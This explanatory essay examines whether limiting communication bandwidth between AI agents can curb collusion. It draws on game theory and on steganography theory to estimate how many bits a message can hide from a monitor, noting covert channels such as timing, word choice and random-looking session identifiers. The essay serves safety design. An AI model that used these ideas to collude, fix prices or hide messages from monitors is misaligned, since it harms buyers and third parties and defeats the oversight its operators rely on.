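# Communication Bandwidth Between AI Agents: Useful Coordination and the Risk of Collusion

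## What bandwidth between AI agents is, and the case for limiting it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor and acting on the results. Agents that share a task send each other messages. The bandwidth between them is how much they can send per message or per unit of time, measured in bits or in tokens, the units of text (often a word or part of one) that a language model reads and writes. A bandwidth limit is any rule that lowers this amount. Engineers usually impose one to save time or money, but work on AI safety gives another reason, which is that agents can use messages to fix prices, form coalitions or pass signals that nobody else can read, as well as to divide up a job. A limit might leave enough bandwidth for the job but too little for these other uses.

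### Why agents send each other messages

*Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which agents split a common goal into tasks, choose tasks from a shared list and message one another directly, mostly with one agent in the lead. Sixteen agents running Anthropic's model Claude built a C compiler of 100,000 lines. Anthropic's own research system is more hierarchical. A lead agent plans the search and creates subagents, which search different places at once and condense their findings for the lead, according to a company post that the developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Most of what a subagent reads never reaches the lead, so the design already limits bandwidth to some extent.

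Agents in a group may work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) points to products where several people's agents fill one food order or work in one team's chat channels. In the paper's four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

An agent can work only from its own context, the text it has received and produced so far. If one agent finds that an approach fails, the others may well keep trying it until a message reaches them. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared directory to write in and set them puzzles from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A team of *k* agents that communicated matched the success rate of 4*k* agents that worked alone, though the rates were low, at 8% or below.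 On another task, four communicating agents wrote a recogniser for handwritten digits in 1,957 bytes, while the best human entry took 2,461. Independent agents could do better than communicating ones when computing power was short or when there was no clear measure of progress.

The same openness also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on swarms of Claude agents.

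### Bits, and what four sentences can carry

Measuring how much agents communicate requires a unit that doesn't depend on what their messages are about. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon defined such a unit by treating a message as a choice from a set of possible messages. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, such as the answer to "has the build finished?" when yes and no are equally likely. Choosing among *M* equally likely options takes log₂ *M* bits. Shannon gives the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, each of which carries five bits.

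Options are rarely equally likely. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe a random choice, and so a measure of how unpredictable the choice is:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of option *i*. An agent that reports "done" nine times in ten and "blocked" the tenth time sends about 0.47 bits per report, less than half of what a coin toss would give. Channel capacity is the largest number of bits a channel can carry reliably per use. The teletype's capacity is five bits per symbol, whether or not the operator has anything unpredictable to send.

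For language models, the symbols are tokens. *Beyond tokens* (2026) treats a message as a sequence of *T* tokens from a vocabulary *V*, so a message can carry at most *T* × log₂ |*V*| bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is about 16.6 bits per token. Ordinary prose carries far less, because most token sequences are gibberish and the sensible ones are partly predictable.

Suppose an agent has to report that its tests passed, and any reader would accept four different sentences as a way of reporting it. By choosing one of the four, the agent can convey log₂ 4 = 2 bits to a partner who knows beforehand what each choice stands for, even though all four may state the same true fact about the tests. Three such reports convey six bits, enough to single out one possibility in 64. Weaver writes in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, to Shannon's theory, that a message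 heavy with meaning and one of pure nonsense can be exactly equal as information.

Economists reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) study messages that bind nobody and affect payoffs only through what others then do. In their example, a job applicant, Sally, tells an employer whether her ability is high or low. Both want her in the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie and the employer has no reason to doubt her. She could say "swordfish" for high and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the employer understood the language. Much of what AI agents write to each other is cheap talk.

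### Collusion and the ways to hide it

Collusion is coordination between agents that serves them or their goals against the interests of the system's designer or third parties. For example, two pricing agents collude when they agree not to undercut each other, at the buyers' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses a slightly broader definition than economists do. It includes agents that were never rivals, if they jointly pursue something nobody wanted from them, and it does not require intent. This makes collusion hard to identify from the messages alone. "I'll take the northern region, you take the southern" is good teamwork between two delivery planners but market-sharing between two competing sellers.

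A covert channel passes information through something not meant to carry it. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that agents barred from writing to each other could still coordinate through the timing or order of their actions. This worry long predates language models and goes back to the computer scientist Butler Lampson's confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on.

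Steganography hides a message inside another message that looks ordinary. The standard example, from Gustavus Simmons, is two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that the warden reads before passing them on. For AI agents, the warden is a monitor, a person or program that reads the messages to detect or block unwanted content. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) calls collusion by steganography "secret collusion" and shows how it can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent is scored on how well it does its main job plus how well it keeps to the rules. If colluding helps with the main job, and the agent loses points only when a monitor catches it, then secret collusion scores higher than both honest work and open collusion, so optimising for the score pushes agents toward it.

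A bandwidth limit looks attractive here because it doesn't depend on understanding the messages, as monitoring does. It applies equally to plain text, code words and languages nobody has seen before.

### Length, usable information and hidden capacity

"How much the agents can say" covers at least three quantities, and a rule that lowers one may leave the others unchanged.

Message length, counted in characters or tokens, is easy to measure and cap, but it is a poor guide to how much information a message carries. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50% redundant, meaning that the structure of the language determines half of what we write and the writer chooses the other half. A 300-word legal notice that an agent attaches to every message carries no bits of information, because the receiver could have predicted every word.

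Usable information is what a particular reader can get out of the message. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a pile of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure these hold a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would crack them. A reader without the key or the computing power gets nothing. So Xu and colleagues fix a family 𝒱 of prediction methods that the reader can really run, and ask how far the message *X* improves the best of them at predicting the thing of interest, *Y*:

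*I*𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *H*𝒱(*Y*) − *H*𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*𝒱(*Y*) is the reader's uncertainty about *Y* without the message, using the best available method, and *H*𝒱(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains with the message. Decrypting a message raises the difference between the two. This could not happen under Shannon's measure, where processing a message never adds information.

Hidden capacity is the number of bits a message can carry without a monitor being able to detect them. It depends on how many different messages the monitor would allow. An agent choosing among four acceptable sentences can hide at most two bits, however long the sentences are. A 300-word legal notice with fixed wording can hide none, while a ten-word remark in free text may hide several.

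Usable information depends on the reader, so comparing readers can also reveal hidden content in use. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) compares two readers of equal ability, a receiver who knows the code and a "sentinel" who does not. The steganographic gap is the difference between how much a message improves the receiver's performance on a task and how much it improves the sentinel's. In an invented example, a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gap is 30 percentage points, or three quarters of the receiver's gain. The gap measures how much hidden content a message carried for one task, while hidden capacity is the most it could have carried.

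Definitions of bandwidth differ in which quantity they use. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the maximum entropy of any single message between agents. Limiting that entropy would cap open and hidden content together, because both count toward the same total. But nobody can set entropy directly. In practice, rules count tokens, and five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can still carry up to 83 bits in theory.

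### What a limit can act on

Real channels have limits anyway. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists bandwidth and latency among them, and notes that agents on a narrow channel need to compress what they send in a way that suits the task. A designer who wants to tighten the channel on purpose can act on any of these:

- Length, with a cap on the tokens or characters in a message. One experiment went as low as five characters for colluding sellers.
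- Frequency: how often an agent may write, or how many rounds of messages come before a decision.
- Vocabulary. Idowu and colleagues suggest restricting messages to a fixed schema of task-relevant fields and filtering free-form text.
- The number of links, meaning who may write to whom. *BANDMAS* (2026), which presents a scheme for scheduling messages between agents, describes earlier methods that prune whole agents or single links from a team.
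- Delay, which holds messages or feedback back until they are less use for steering others.

### The two curves

Useful performance, *U*(*B*), and the harm from collusion, *D*(*B*), can both be treated as functions of bandwidth *B*, measured in bits per message. *U* might be the share of tasks a team completes, and *D* might be how much extra the buyers pay. The case for limiting bandwidth is the claim that at some setting *B*\*, *U* is still close to its best value while *D* is close to *D*(0), the harm that remains when the agents exchange nothing.

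*D*(0) need not be zero, because some harm can arise without messages, and limiting them does not reduce it. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. Hammond and colleagues add that a common cause, as well as messages, can correlate two agents' decisions, and two copies of one model have a very large cause in common.

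The curve for useful work has an odd feature too: it can fall as bandwidth grows. Yu and colleagues prove that with unlimited bandwidth a team can do exactly what a single agent does, simply by passing everything along. Any difference between the two must therefore come from compression. Write *M* for everything the first agent has in its context, *m* for the message it passes on, and Δ for the information in *M* that the next agent needed and *m* left out. The gain from compressing is

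*G* = *H*(*M* | *m*) − *β*Δ

The first term is the clutter removed from what the next agent has to read. The second is the loss, weighted by *β*, which is larger for stronger models because they cope well with clutter and gain less from its removal. A tight limit may therefore improve a weak model's work but damage a strong one's, so *B*\* may need to change as models get better.

Part of this curve has been measured for agents that do not use language. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained agents to compress their messages and decide when to send them. The agents performed 181.8% better than agents with no communication, and bandwidth use fell by 71.4%. This is encouraging for *U*(*B*) at low values of *B*, but the study measured task success, so it leaves *D*(*B*) open.

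### Three conditions

Idowu and colleagues favor restricted messages, arguing that they reduce agents' capacity for covert coordination and preserve what legitimate work needs. They concede that such restrictions hinder legitimate cooperation. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on three conditions.

1. Useful work requires fewer bits than collusion does. Otherwise any limit tight enough to stop the collusion stops the work first. It is not obvious that the condition holds in general: a useful finding may take pages to explain, while "I won't bid" takes one bit.

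2. The limit also lowers hidden capacity. A cap on visible text does little if the agents can move their arrangement into word choice or timing and leave the visible text for the job.

3. Harm rises with the number of bits. Some hidden capacity will probably survive any limit that leaves agents able to work. If harm grows bit by bit, a small remainder does little damage. If most of the harm comes with the first bit or two, cutting a thousand bits to ten achieves almost nothing.

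Each kind of evidence bears on one or more of these. Game theory gives the minimum number of bits needed for coordination, honest or not, so it bears on whether work really takes fewer bits than collusion. Information theory, tests of hidden signalling and the limits engineers already use bear on how far a limit restricts hidden capacity. Computer security offers decades of experience with how much damage a small leak can do. Experiments with language-model agents can measure parts of both curves directly. The nearest equivalents with people are auctions, markets and laboratory games that restricted what participants could tell each other. These bear mainly on the bit counts and on how harm grows.

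## Cheap talk in game theory and how many bits coordination needs

Two agents can fail to coordinate even when neither knows anything that the other doesn't. Game theorists often study this in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters each go after a stag or after rabbits without seeing the other's choice, and catching a stag takes both of them. Farrell and Rabin use these payoffs, with Artemis's first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
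|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no player could improve on by changing only their own. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits. Both do better if they both hunt stag, but hunting stag is riskier. If Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability *p*, she expects 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if *p* is above 7/8.

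A single bit, "stag" or "rabbits", is enough to name one of the two equilibria, and naming one of *k* takes log₂ *k* bits. Farrell and Rabin also describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a town with four eateries. Meeting at any of three gives each of them a payoff of 3, and meeting at the fourth, by the railway station, gives each 1. If they can't talk, they may still both go to the station because it is the obvious place to meet, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two bits are enough to name any of the four eateries, so they can raise each payoff from 1 to 3, and further bits can't raise it more.

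These counts assume that the players already agree on what the options are and what the words mean. There is always an equilibrium in which Roberto ignores whatever Susan says and Susan, knowing this, babbles. Farrell and Rabin rule this out by assuming that people share a rich language and consider a message's literal meaning before deciding whether to believe it. Language models trained on similar text probably meet that assumption about as well as people do.

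### Is a promise to hunt stag worth anything?

Roberto also needs a reason to believe what he hears. Farrell and Rabin call a statement of intent self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to carry it out, and self-signaling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the statement is true. "I'm off to Eatery 2" meets both conditions.

The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signaling. Suppose Artemis has decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 7 if Calliope also hunts rabbits and 8 if Calliope hunts stag. Artemis would announce "stag" whatever she planned to do, so Robert Aumann concluded in 1990 that Calliope learns nothing from the announcement.

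Farrell replied that timing matters. If Artemis speaks before she has decided, and expects Calliope to believe her, her best plan is to say "stag" and then hunt it. Aumann's argument is stronger when the speaker has already chosen. Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of the objection but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on the stag. Gary Charness tested this in *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* with one-way messages, varying whether the sender chose the message or the action first. When the message came first, players coordinated well on the stag, which suggests that one bit can help people coordinate even where strict reasoning implies it can't. Researchers have since tested one-word messages between language models in the same game, which a later section covers.

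### How a conflict of interest limits what a message can say

Often one agent knows a fact that another needs, but the two prefer slightly different responses to it. Such mixed motives are normal. The background paper for Aumann and Schelling's 2005 Nobel Prize credits Schelling with stressing that almost all decisions involving several people combine common and conflicting interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of talk under these conditions.

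1. Chance picks a state *θ* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the sender sees it.
2. The sender sends the receiver a message, which costs nothing and need not be true.
3. The receiver chooses an action *a*. The receiver's payoff is −(*θ* − *a*)², so the receiver wants *a* to equal *θ*. The sender's payoff is −(*θ* + *b* − *a*)², so the sender wants *a* to equal *θ* + *b*. Both know the bias *b*.

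A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser to a central bank. The adviser and the bank agree that a weaker economy calls for lower interest rates, but the adviser always wants them a little lower than the bank does.

Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the receiver believed every number, the sender would report *θ* + *b*. Discounting the report doesn't help either, because the sender can add the discount back on. Vague messages can survive, though. Suppose the sender says only which of *N* intervals the state lies in. The receiver's best action is then the midpoint of that interval. A sender whose state falls exactly on the boundary *θᵢ* between two intervals must be indifferent between the two midpoints, which means that the sender's ideal action lies halfway between them:

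*θᵢ* + *b* = ½ [ (*θᵢ₋₁* + *θᵢ*)/2 + (*θᵢ* + *θᵢ₊₁*)/2 ]

Rearranging gives

*θᵢ₊₁* − *θᵢ* = (*θᵢ* − *θᵢ₋₁*) + 4*b*

so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. The lengths have to add up to 1. If the lowest interval has length *ℓ*, then *Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1, and *ℓ* is positive only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

When *b* = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the sender can use at most three messages. The intervals have lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, which puts the cut-points at 2/15 and 7/15. The receiver's three actions are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A sender who sees *θ* = 0.10 would like an action of 0.15. The smallest available lie, claiming the middle interval, would raise the action to 0.30, which is further from 0.15 than 0.07 is, so the sender tells the truth.

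With these probabilities the message has an entropy of about 1.4 bits. That is still useful to the receiver, whose average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.016. The same calculation for other biases gives:

| Bias *b* | Most messages in equilibrium | Information carried (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 |

When the bias is small, conveying one more bit requires cutting the bias to roughly a quarter of its size. At *b* = 0.05, incentives limit informative talk long before a bandwidth limit would. A channel that can carry 10,000 bits conveys no more than one that can carry two, because the receiver would not believe a more precise message.

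When *b* = 0, the incentive limit disappears, and the sender can report *θ* to as many digits as the channel allows. This applies to an honest team and also to colluders who share a goal at someone else's expense. A bandwidth limit therefore most restricts agents that trust each other, whether they are honest or colluding.

The model assumes that one message is sent once and arrives intact. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) lets the channel occasionally replace the message with a random one. At *b* = 0.10, the best equilibrium without noise has two intervals and an average squared error of 37/1200. With an error in one transmission out of 126, three intervals become possible and the average squared error falls to 36/1200, even counting the garbled messages. A receiver who suspects a garbled message shifts its response toward the average, which is the direction the sender wants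 when the state is low. For biases between 0.25 and 0.5, where a perfect channel allows no informative talk, noise makes some possible. The gain in the worked example is small, but it means that a worse channel does not always convey less information. Blume and colleagues also cite a result by Krishna and Morgan that several rounds of talk almost always allow a better outcome than a single message, so a cap on rounds can remove information that a cap on message length would not.

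### What cartels use messages for

Sellers who collude have partly shared interests. All of them want high prices, but each would gain by quietly undercutting the rest. A prisoner's dilemma from Farrell and Rabin, originally about effort in a joint project, can model this situation. If both sellers keep prices high, each earns 7. If both cut prices, each earns 6. A seller who cuts alone earns 8 and leaves the other with 5.

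If they play once, talk can't help, because cutting is better whatever the other does. Suppose instead that they play indefinitely and can see each other's prices. Each holds the high price until somebody cuts, and then cuts forever. If a seller values a payoff in the next round at *δ* times the same payoff now, holding the price is better when

7 ≥ 8(1 − *δ*) + 6*δ*

which means *δ* ≥ ½. Enforcing the arrangement takes no messages, since the prices themselves show who has cheated. The sellers need only arrive at this equilibrium and not at another, which may take a bit or two, or nothing if it is focal. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, give examples of markets where sellers can reach collusive profits without communicating and of others where they would have to talk.

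An invitation to collude has the same weakness as the promise to hunt stag. A seller who says "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine" wants the rival to agree even if the seller plans to cheat. Farrell and Rabin still do not conclude that such talk is harmless. They point out that antitrust law forbids it and that experimental evidence generally supports the law.

Messages become more valuable when cheating is hard to see. The economist George Stigler analysed this problem in 1964. Sellers can give large customers secret discounts, so each firm knows its own sales but not its rivals' prices. A month of poor sales could mean that a rival cheated or that demand was weak. Economists call this private monitoring, because each firm has its own noisy evidence and doesn't know what the others have seen. A cartel that starts a price war after every bad month loses much of its profit, but one that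 never does invites cheating.

*On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) adds cheap talk to Stigler's setting. After each round, the firms tell each other how their sales went, and nobody can check the reports. Awaya and Krishna assume that the firms' sales are closely correlated when they charge the same price and less so when one undercuts the other. A firm that has kept to the agreed price can therefore predict its rival's report fairly well from its own sales. A firm that has secretly cut its price can't predict as well, so its report is more likely to clash with its rival's, and a clash sets off a price war. Awaya and Krishna prove that, under certain conditions, the firms can get close to perfect collusion with talk, while every equilibrium without talk falls short by a definite margin.

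In their construction, each firm reports only whether its sales were high or low, which is at most one bit per firm per round. Shutting off communication altogether would therefore reduce the harm, but cutting it from a thousand bits to one would not. The result requires sales to be correlated in the right way and firms to care enough about future profits.

Real cartels exchange figures like these. Spector (2019), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, notes that many collusive agreements have involved self-reported sales data, which competitors use to check that everyone keeps to an agreed market share. In Spector's model, the reports help firms collude even though they are unverifiable and the true figures come out later. They let the firms respond to an unexpected swing in sales by shifting market share back instead of starting a price war. A later section covers experiments on whether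 language models fix prices when they can talk.

### Coordinating on a signal that neither agent sends

Aumann showed in 1974 that players can do better by acting on correlated signals from outside the game. He called the result a correlated equilibrium. Suppose two agents want the same server, and each can push ahead or yield. Each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both push. If only one pushes, it gets 7 and the other gets 2.

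A mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both agents yield, only the first pushes, or only the second does. It then tells each agent only its own part. An agent that hears "push" knows that the other heard "yield", so it gets 7 from pushing and 6 from yielding. An agent that hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard "push" or "yield". It expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from pushing, so it yields. Neither agent gains by disobeying, and each gets 5 on average. If they randomised independently, the best they could do in equilibrium would be about 4.67 each.

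Each instruction has an entropy of about 0.92 bits, and the agents don't send any of those bits to each other. When a public signal is enough, they don't need a mediator either. Two sellers could use the date to take turns making the low bid. Players with no such signal can create one themselves. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, two players say "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If the words match, they play one player's preferred equilibrium, and otherwise they play the other's. Each player sends one bit, and neither can determine the result alone.

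Aumann's analysis assumes that the agents understand the signal in the same way and know its probabilities. It also assumes that each agent works out that following the signal is in its interest, and trusts the other to do the same.

### The least communication for a given pattern of action

*Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) finds the lowest communication rates at which agents in several small networks can produce a given pattern of joint behavior. The pattern is a joint probability distribution over the agents' actions. The required rates depend on whether chance has already fixed any agent's action.

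If it hasn't, the agents can produce any pattern without communicating, as long as they have agreed on a plan beforehand and share a source of randomness. A time stamp used to seed a random number generator is enough to provide that randomness.

Now suppose that chance fixes agent X's action, and agent Y has to respond to it. The lowest rate, in bits per action, is the mutual information between the two actions:

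*R* ≥ *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

The rate is how much knowing X's action reduces the uncertainty about Y's, and it can be small. Suppose there are *k* tasks, X gets one at random, and Y has to take a different one. Y's choice has entropy log₂ *k* overall and log₂(*k* − 1) once X's task is known, so the rate is log₂(*k*/(*k* − 1)). If Y had to choose the same task as X, the rate would be log₂ *k*.

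| Number of options *k* | Bits to match the other agent | Bits to avoid the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.0014 |

These figures are averages over a long run of tasks that X can see in advance and describe together. For a single task, X can send one bit to say which half of the list its task is in, and Y can pick something from the other half.

Cutting the links between agents does not always stop them from coordinating. Cuff and colleagues add an agent Z that receives no messages. Y and Z can still coordinate, because chance has fixed neither of their actions and they can follow a common plan. They lose this ability only to the extent that Y has to follow X. If X's action is random and Y must copy it exactly, Y cannot coordinate with Z at all.

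Cuff and colleagues leave out incentives, including any reason an agent might have to lie. Their agents simply follow a code designed for them. The rates are therefore minimums for agents that already want the same pattern and have had time to prepare for it.

### Does collusion need more bits than useful work?

The case for limiting bandwidth depends on useful work taking fewer bits than collusion, and these models don't imply that it does in general. Both log₂ *k* and *I*(*X*; *Y*) depend on the number of options and what each agent already knows, not on the purpose of the coordination. Two research agents need an average of 0.15 bits per choice to avoid searching the same one of ten archives, and two sellers need the same amount to avoid selling in the same one of ten regions.

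Useful coordination often needs more bits than collusion does. Much useful communication happens because one agent has found something the other could not have guessed. Telling a colleague which of a million lines of code contains a fault takes about 20 bits, before any explanation of what is wrong, while the sales report in Awaya and Krishna's cartel takes one bit. A cap of five bits per message would therefore block the bug report but still allow the sales report.

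Reaching an agreement may take more communication than maintaining one. Sellers with different costs and a long list of products have to agree on who gets what, and Farrell and Rabin warn that when players prefer different equilibria, arguing over them can use up much of the gain. A tight cap on bandwidth could stop such a negotiation, but only if it is in force from the start, because the sellers need to agree only once and can then keep the arrangement going with a few bits per round. Agents built on the same model may not need to negotiate at all if they find the same arrangement obvious. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that such focal points can settle in advance what a message is about, so that a single bit may be enough to cause a harmful outcome.

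Conflicting interests predict where collusion will be hard better than bit counts do. Agents that would each gain by cheating their partners need credible promises and a way to detect cheating, while agents that share a goal need neither. A designer who can keep agents' interests in conflict may therefore prevent more collusion than one who shortens their messages. But by Crawford and Sobel's argument, agents with conflicting interests also tell each other less when they are doing honest work.

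All of this assumes that players work out their best move and expect others to do the same, but language models don't always behave like that. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open-weight models play repeated games, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. In one game, one action was best whatever the other player did. Without messages, both players in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs switched back and forth between the two actions every round, which no rational player would do. Across all the games, messages cut the rate of switching from 63.8% to 18.9%, and play moved toward mutual cooperation. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones may come closer to the theory. For models like these, though, a message seems to help an agent stick to one course of action, an effect that the equilibrium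 models don't include. Such agents may need more communication than the theoretical minimum for both useful work and collusion.

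## Information theory and how many bits a message can hide

In Awaya and Krishna's model of a cartel, each firm reports its sales using at most one bit per round. If agents can hide that much inside messages that look like ordinary work, a monitor who reads every word won't stop them. In 1983, Simmons used a story about two prisoners to ask how much information can pass unnoticed.

### The prisoners' problem

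The prisoners want to plan their escape in notes that the warden reads. He lets them write because he hopes to pass off a forgery as a real note. The prisoners expect this, so they insist on adding digits to each note to prove who wrote it, and the warden agrees.

The prisoners can hide their plan in the authentication digits. As Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, a note with *m* bits of open text and *r* bits of authentication can carry *l* hidden bits, for any *l* below *r*. The open text doesn't change, but only *r* − *l* bits still guard against forgery. If *r* is 20 and *l* is 10, a forger's chance of success rises from about one in a million to one in 1,024. The warden can't find the hidden message by studying the open text, because the message is in the authentication digits, which he already expects to look arbitrary.

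### What any detector can achieve

Simmons's scheme depends on one particular kind of note. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, which revises a paper from 1998, gave a definition of "unnoticed" that applies to any kind of message. The sender is either behaving normally or hiding something. Normal messages follow a probability distribution *P*_C, and messages with hidden content follow *P*_S. The monitor knows both distributions and the hiding method, but not the secret key that the sender and receiver share. Cachin measures how far apart the distributions are by their Kullback-Leibler divergence:

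*D*(*P*_C ‖ *P*_S) = Σ *P*_C(*x*) log₂ [ *P*_C(*x*) / *P*_S(*x*) ]

For each possible message *x*, relative entropy divides the probability that a normal sender would send *x* by the probability that a sender hiding information would. It then averages the logarithm of that ratio over the normal sender's messages. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent normally reports success with "done" or "finished" equally often, but writes "done" 60% of the time when it is hiding something. The divergence between the two word distributions is then 0.029 bits per message.

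A detector turns each message into a verdict of "normal" or "hiding", and no processing of the messages can increase the divergence between their distributions. If *α* is the chance of a false alarm and *β* the chance of missing a hidden message, every detector must therefore satisfy

*α* log₂ [ *α* / (1 − *β*) ] + (1 − *α*) log₂ [ (1 − *α*) / *β* ] ≤ *D*

With no false alarms, the bound on the detector's miss rate reduces to *β* ≥ 2^(−*D*). At a divergence of 0.1 bits, such a detector misses at least 93% of hidden messages. At the same divergence, a detector that wrongly accuses 1% of innocent senders can catch at most about 10% of those who hide messages. More computing power doesn't help, and at a divergence of zero the detector can do no better than guessing.

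Repetition helps the monitor because the divergence adds up over independent messages. In 1,000 reports, a monitor who expects about 500 to contain "done" will find about 600, which is more than six standard deviations too many. For long sequences, Cachin divides the divergence by the number of messages. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* objects that this average can shrink to zero while the total, which a patient monitor can use, still grows without limit.

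Cachin also warns that the definition is only as good as the description of normal traffic. A message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, looks like a string of random bits. It is perfectly hidden if the prisoners normally send each other random bits, but no warden would allow that. Designers of agent systems may allow it, because agents often pass each other random-looking session identifiers. A random 128-bit identifier can hide 128 bits of a message.

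### The entropy bound

If a sender's messages match normal traffic perfectly, no detector can catch them, but the amount of information they can hide is still limited. Let *E* be the hidden message, *K* the shared key and *S* the message the monitor sees.

1. The receiver can work out *E* from *S* and *K* together, and *K* alone reveals nothing about *E*. Everything the receiver learns about *E* therefore comes from seeing *S*, so *H*(*E*) = *I*(*E*; *S* | *K*).
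2. A message can't convey more information than its own unpredictability, so *I*(*E*; *S* | *K*) ≤ *H*(*S* | *K*) ≤ *H*(*S*).
3. If hiding is perfectly undetectable, *S* has the same distribution as a normal message *C*, so *H*(*S*) = *H*(*C*).

Together these give

*H*(*E*) ≤ *H*(*C*)

A hidden message can't contain more bits than the entropy of normal messages. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) derives the same limit from a more general formula.

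A message of 100 tokens can hide at most 100 bits if each token, given the ones before it, has an entropy of one bit. Its vocabulary alone would allow up to about 1,660 bits, but the predictability of normal writing removes most of that capacity. Even so, 100 bits are enough to single out one possibility in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰.

Replacing the free text with a form that has one field and eight valid entries would limit the hidden message to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If agents normally choose one entry 65% of the time and each of the others 5%, a sender that must match those frequencies can hide only about 1.9 bits. Halving the length of the free text would still leave about 50 bits.

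The entry is supposed to report something, so those three bits aren't free for a hidden message either. If only one entry is true and the monitor can check it against the facts, the agent has to send that entry and can't hide anything in it. Otherwise the agent can use all three bits for a hidden message, but the entry then no longer reports the facts.

### Counting the acceptable alternatives

Many monitors pass or block each message individually, without tracking frequencies. Harmsen and Pearlman show that if messages arrive unchanged, the hidden capacity against such a monitor is the base-2 logarithm of the number of messages it would pass. So the four acceptable sentences in the earlier example can hide two bits. If agents normally use one of the sentences 70% of the time and the others 10% each, a monitor that also checks frequencies lowers the limit to 1.36 bits.

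Hidden capacity in bits is the logarithm of the number of messages allowed, so blocking many messages may reduce it only slightly. In one of Harmsen and Pearlman's examples, the detector blocks every string of 0s and 1s that has more 1s than 0s. For strings of 101 digits, this is exactly half of all strings, but capacity falls only from 101 bits to 100. To cut it from 100 bits to 10, a monitor would have to block all but one in 2⁹⁰ of the messages it previously let through. Word filters are unlikely to achieve this, but requiring messages to follow a fixed form can do so easily.

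Harmsen and Pearlman also prove that shrinking the set of permitted messages never raises the capacity, and that two monitors in a row allow no more capacity than the stricter one alone. They assume that the sender knows exactly what the monitor permits, so their figures are worst cases for the monitor. An agent that had to guess would hide fewer bits.

### Monitors with limited computing power

Cachin's monitor can run any test whatever, which no real monitor can. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, require only that no efficient test can detect the hidden message. In the journal version of the paper, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford define this through a game. The warden chooses some secret messages and gives them to a machine. The machine either hides them in its output or ignores them and produces normal messages. The warden knows the hiding method, the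 distribution of normal messages and everything sent so far, but not the key. The warden's advantage is

| Pr(answers "hidden" when the machine is hiding) − Pr(answers "hidden" when it is not) |

The scheme is secure if this is negligible for every warden with a feasible amount of computing time. Hopper and colleagues prove that secure schemes exist under these assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography already relies on them.
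- The sender and receiver share a key.
- The sender can draw samples of what it would normally say next, given the conversation so far.
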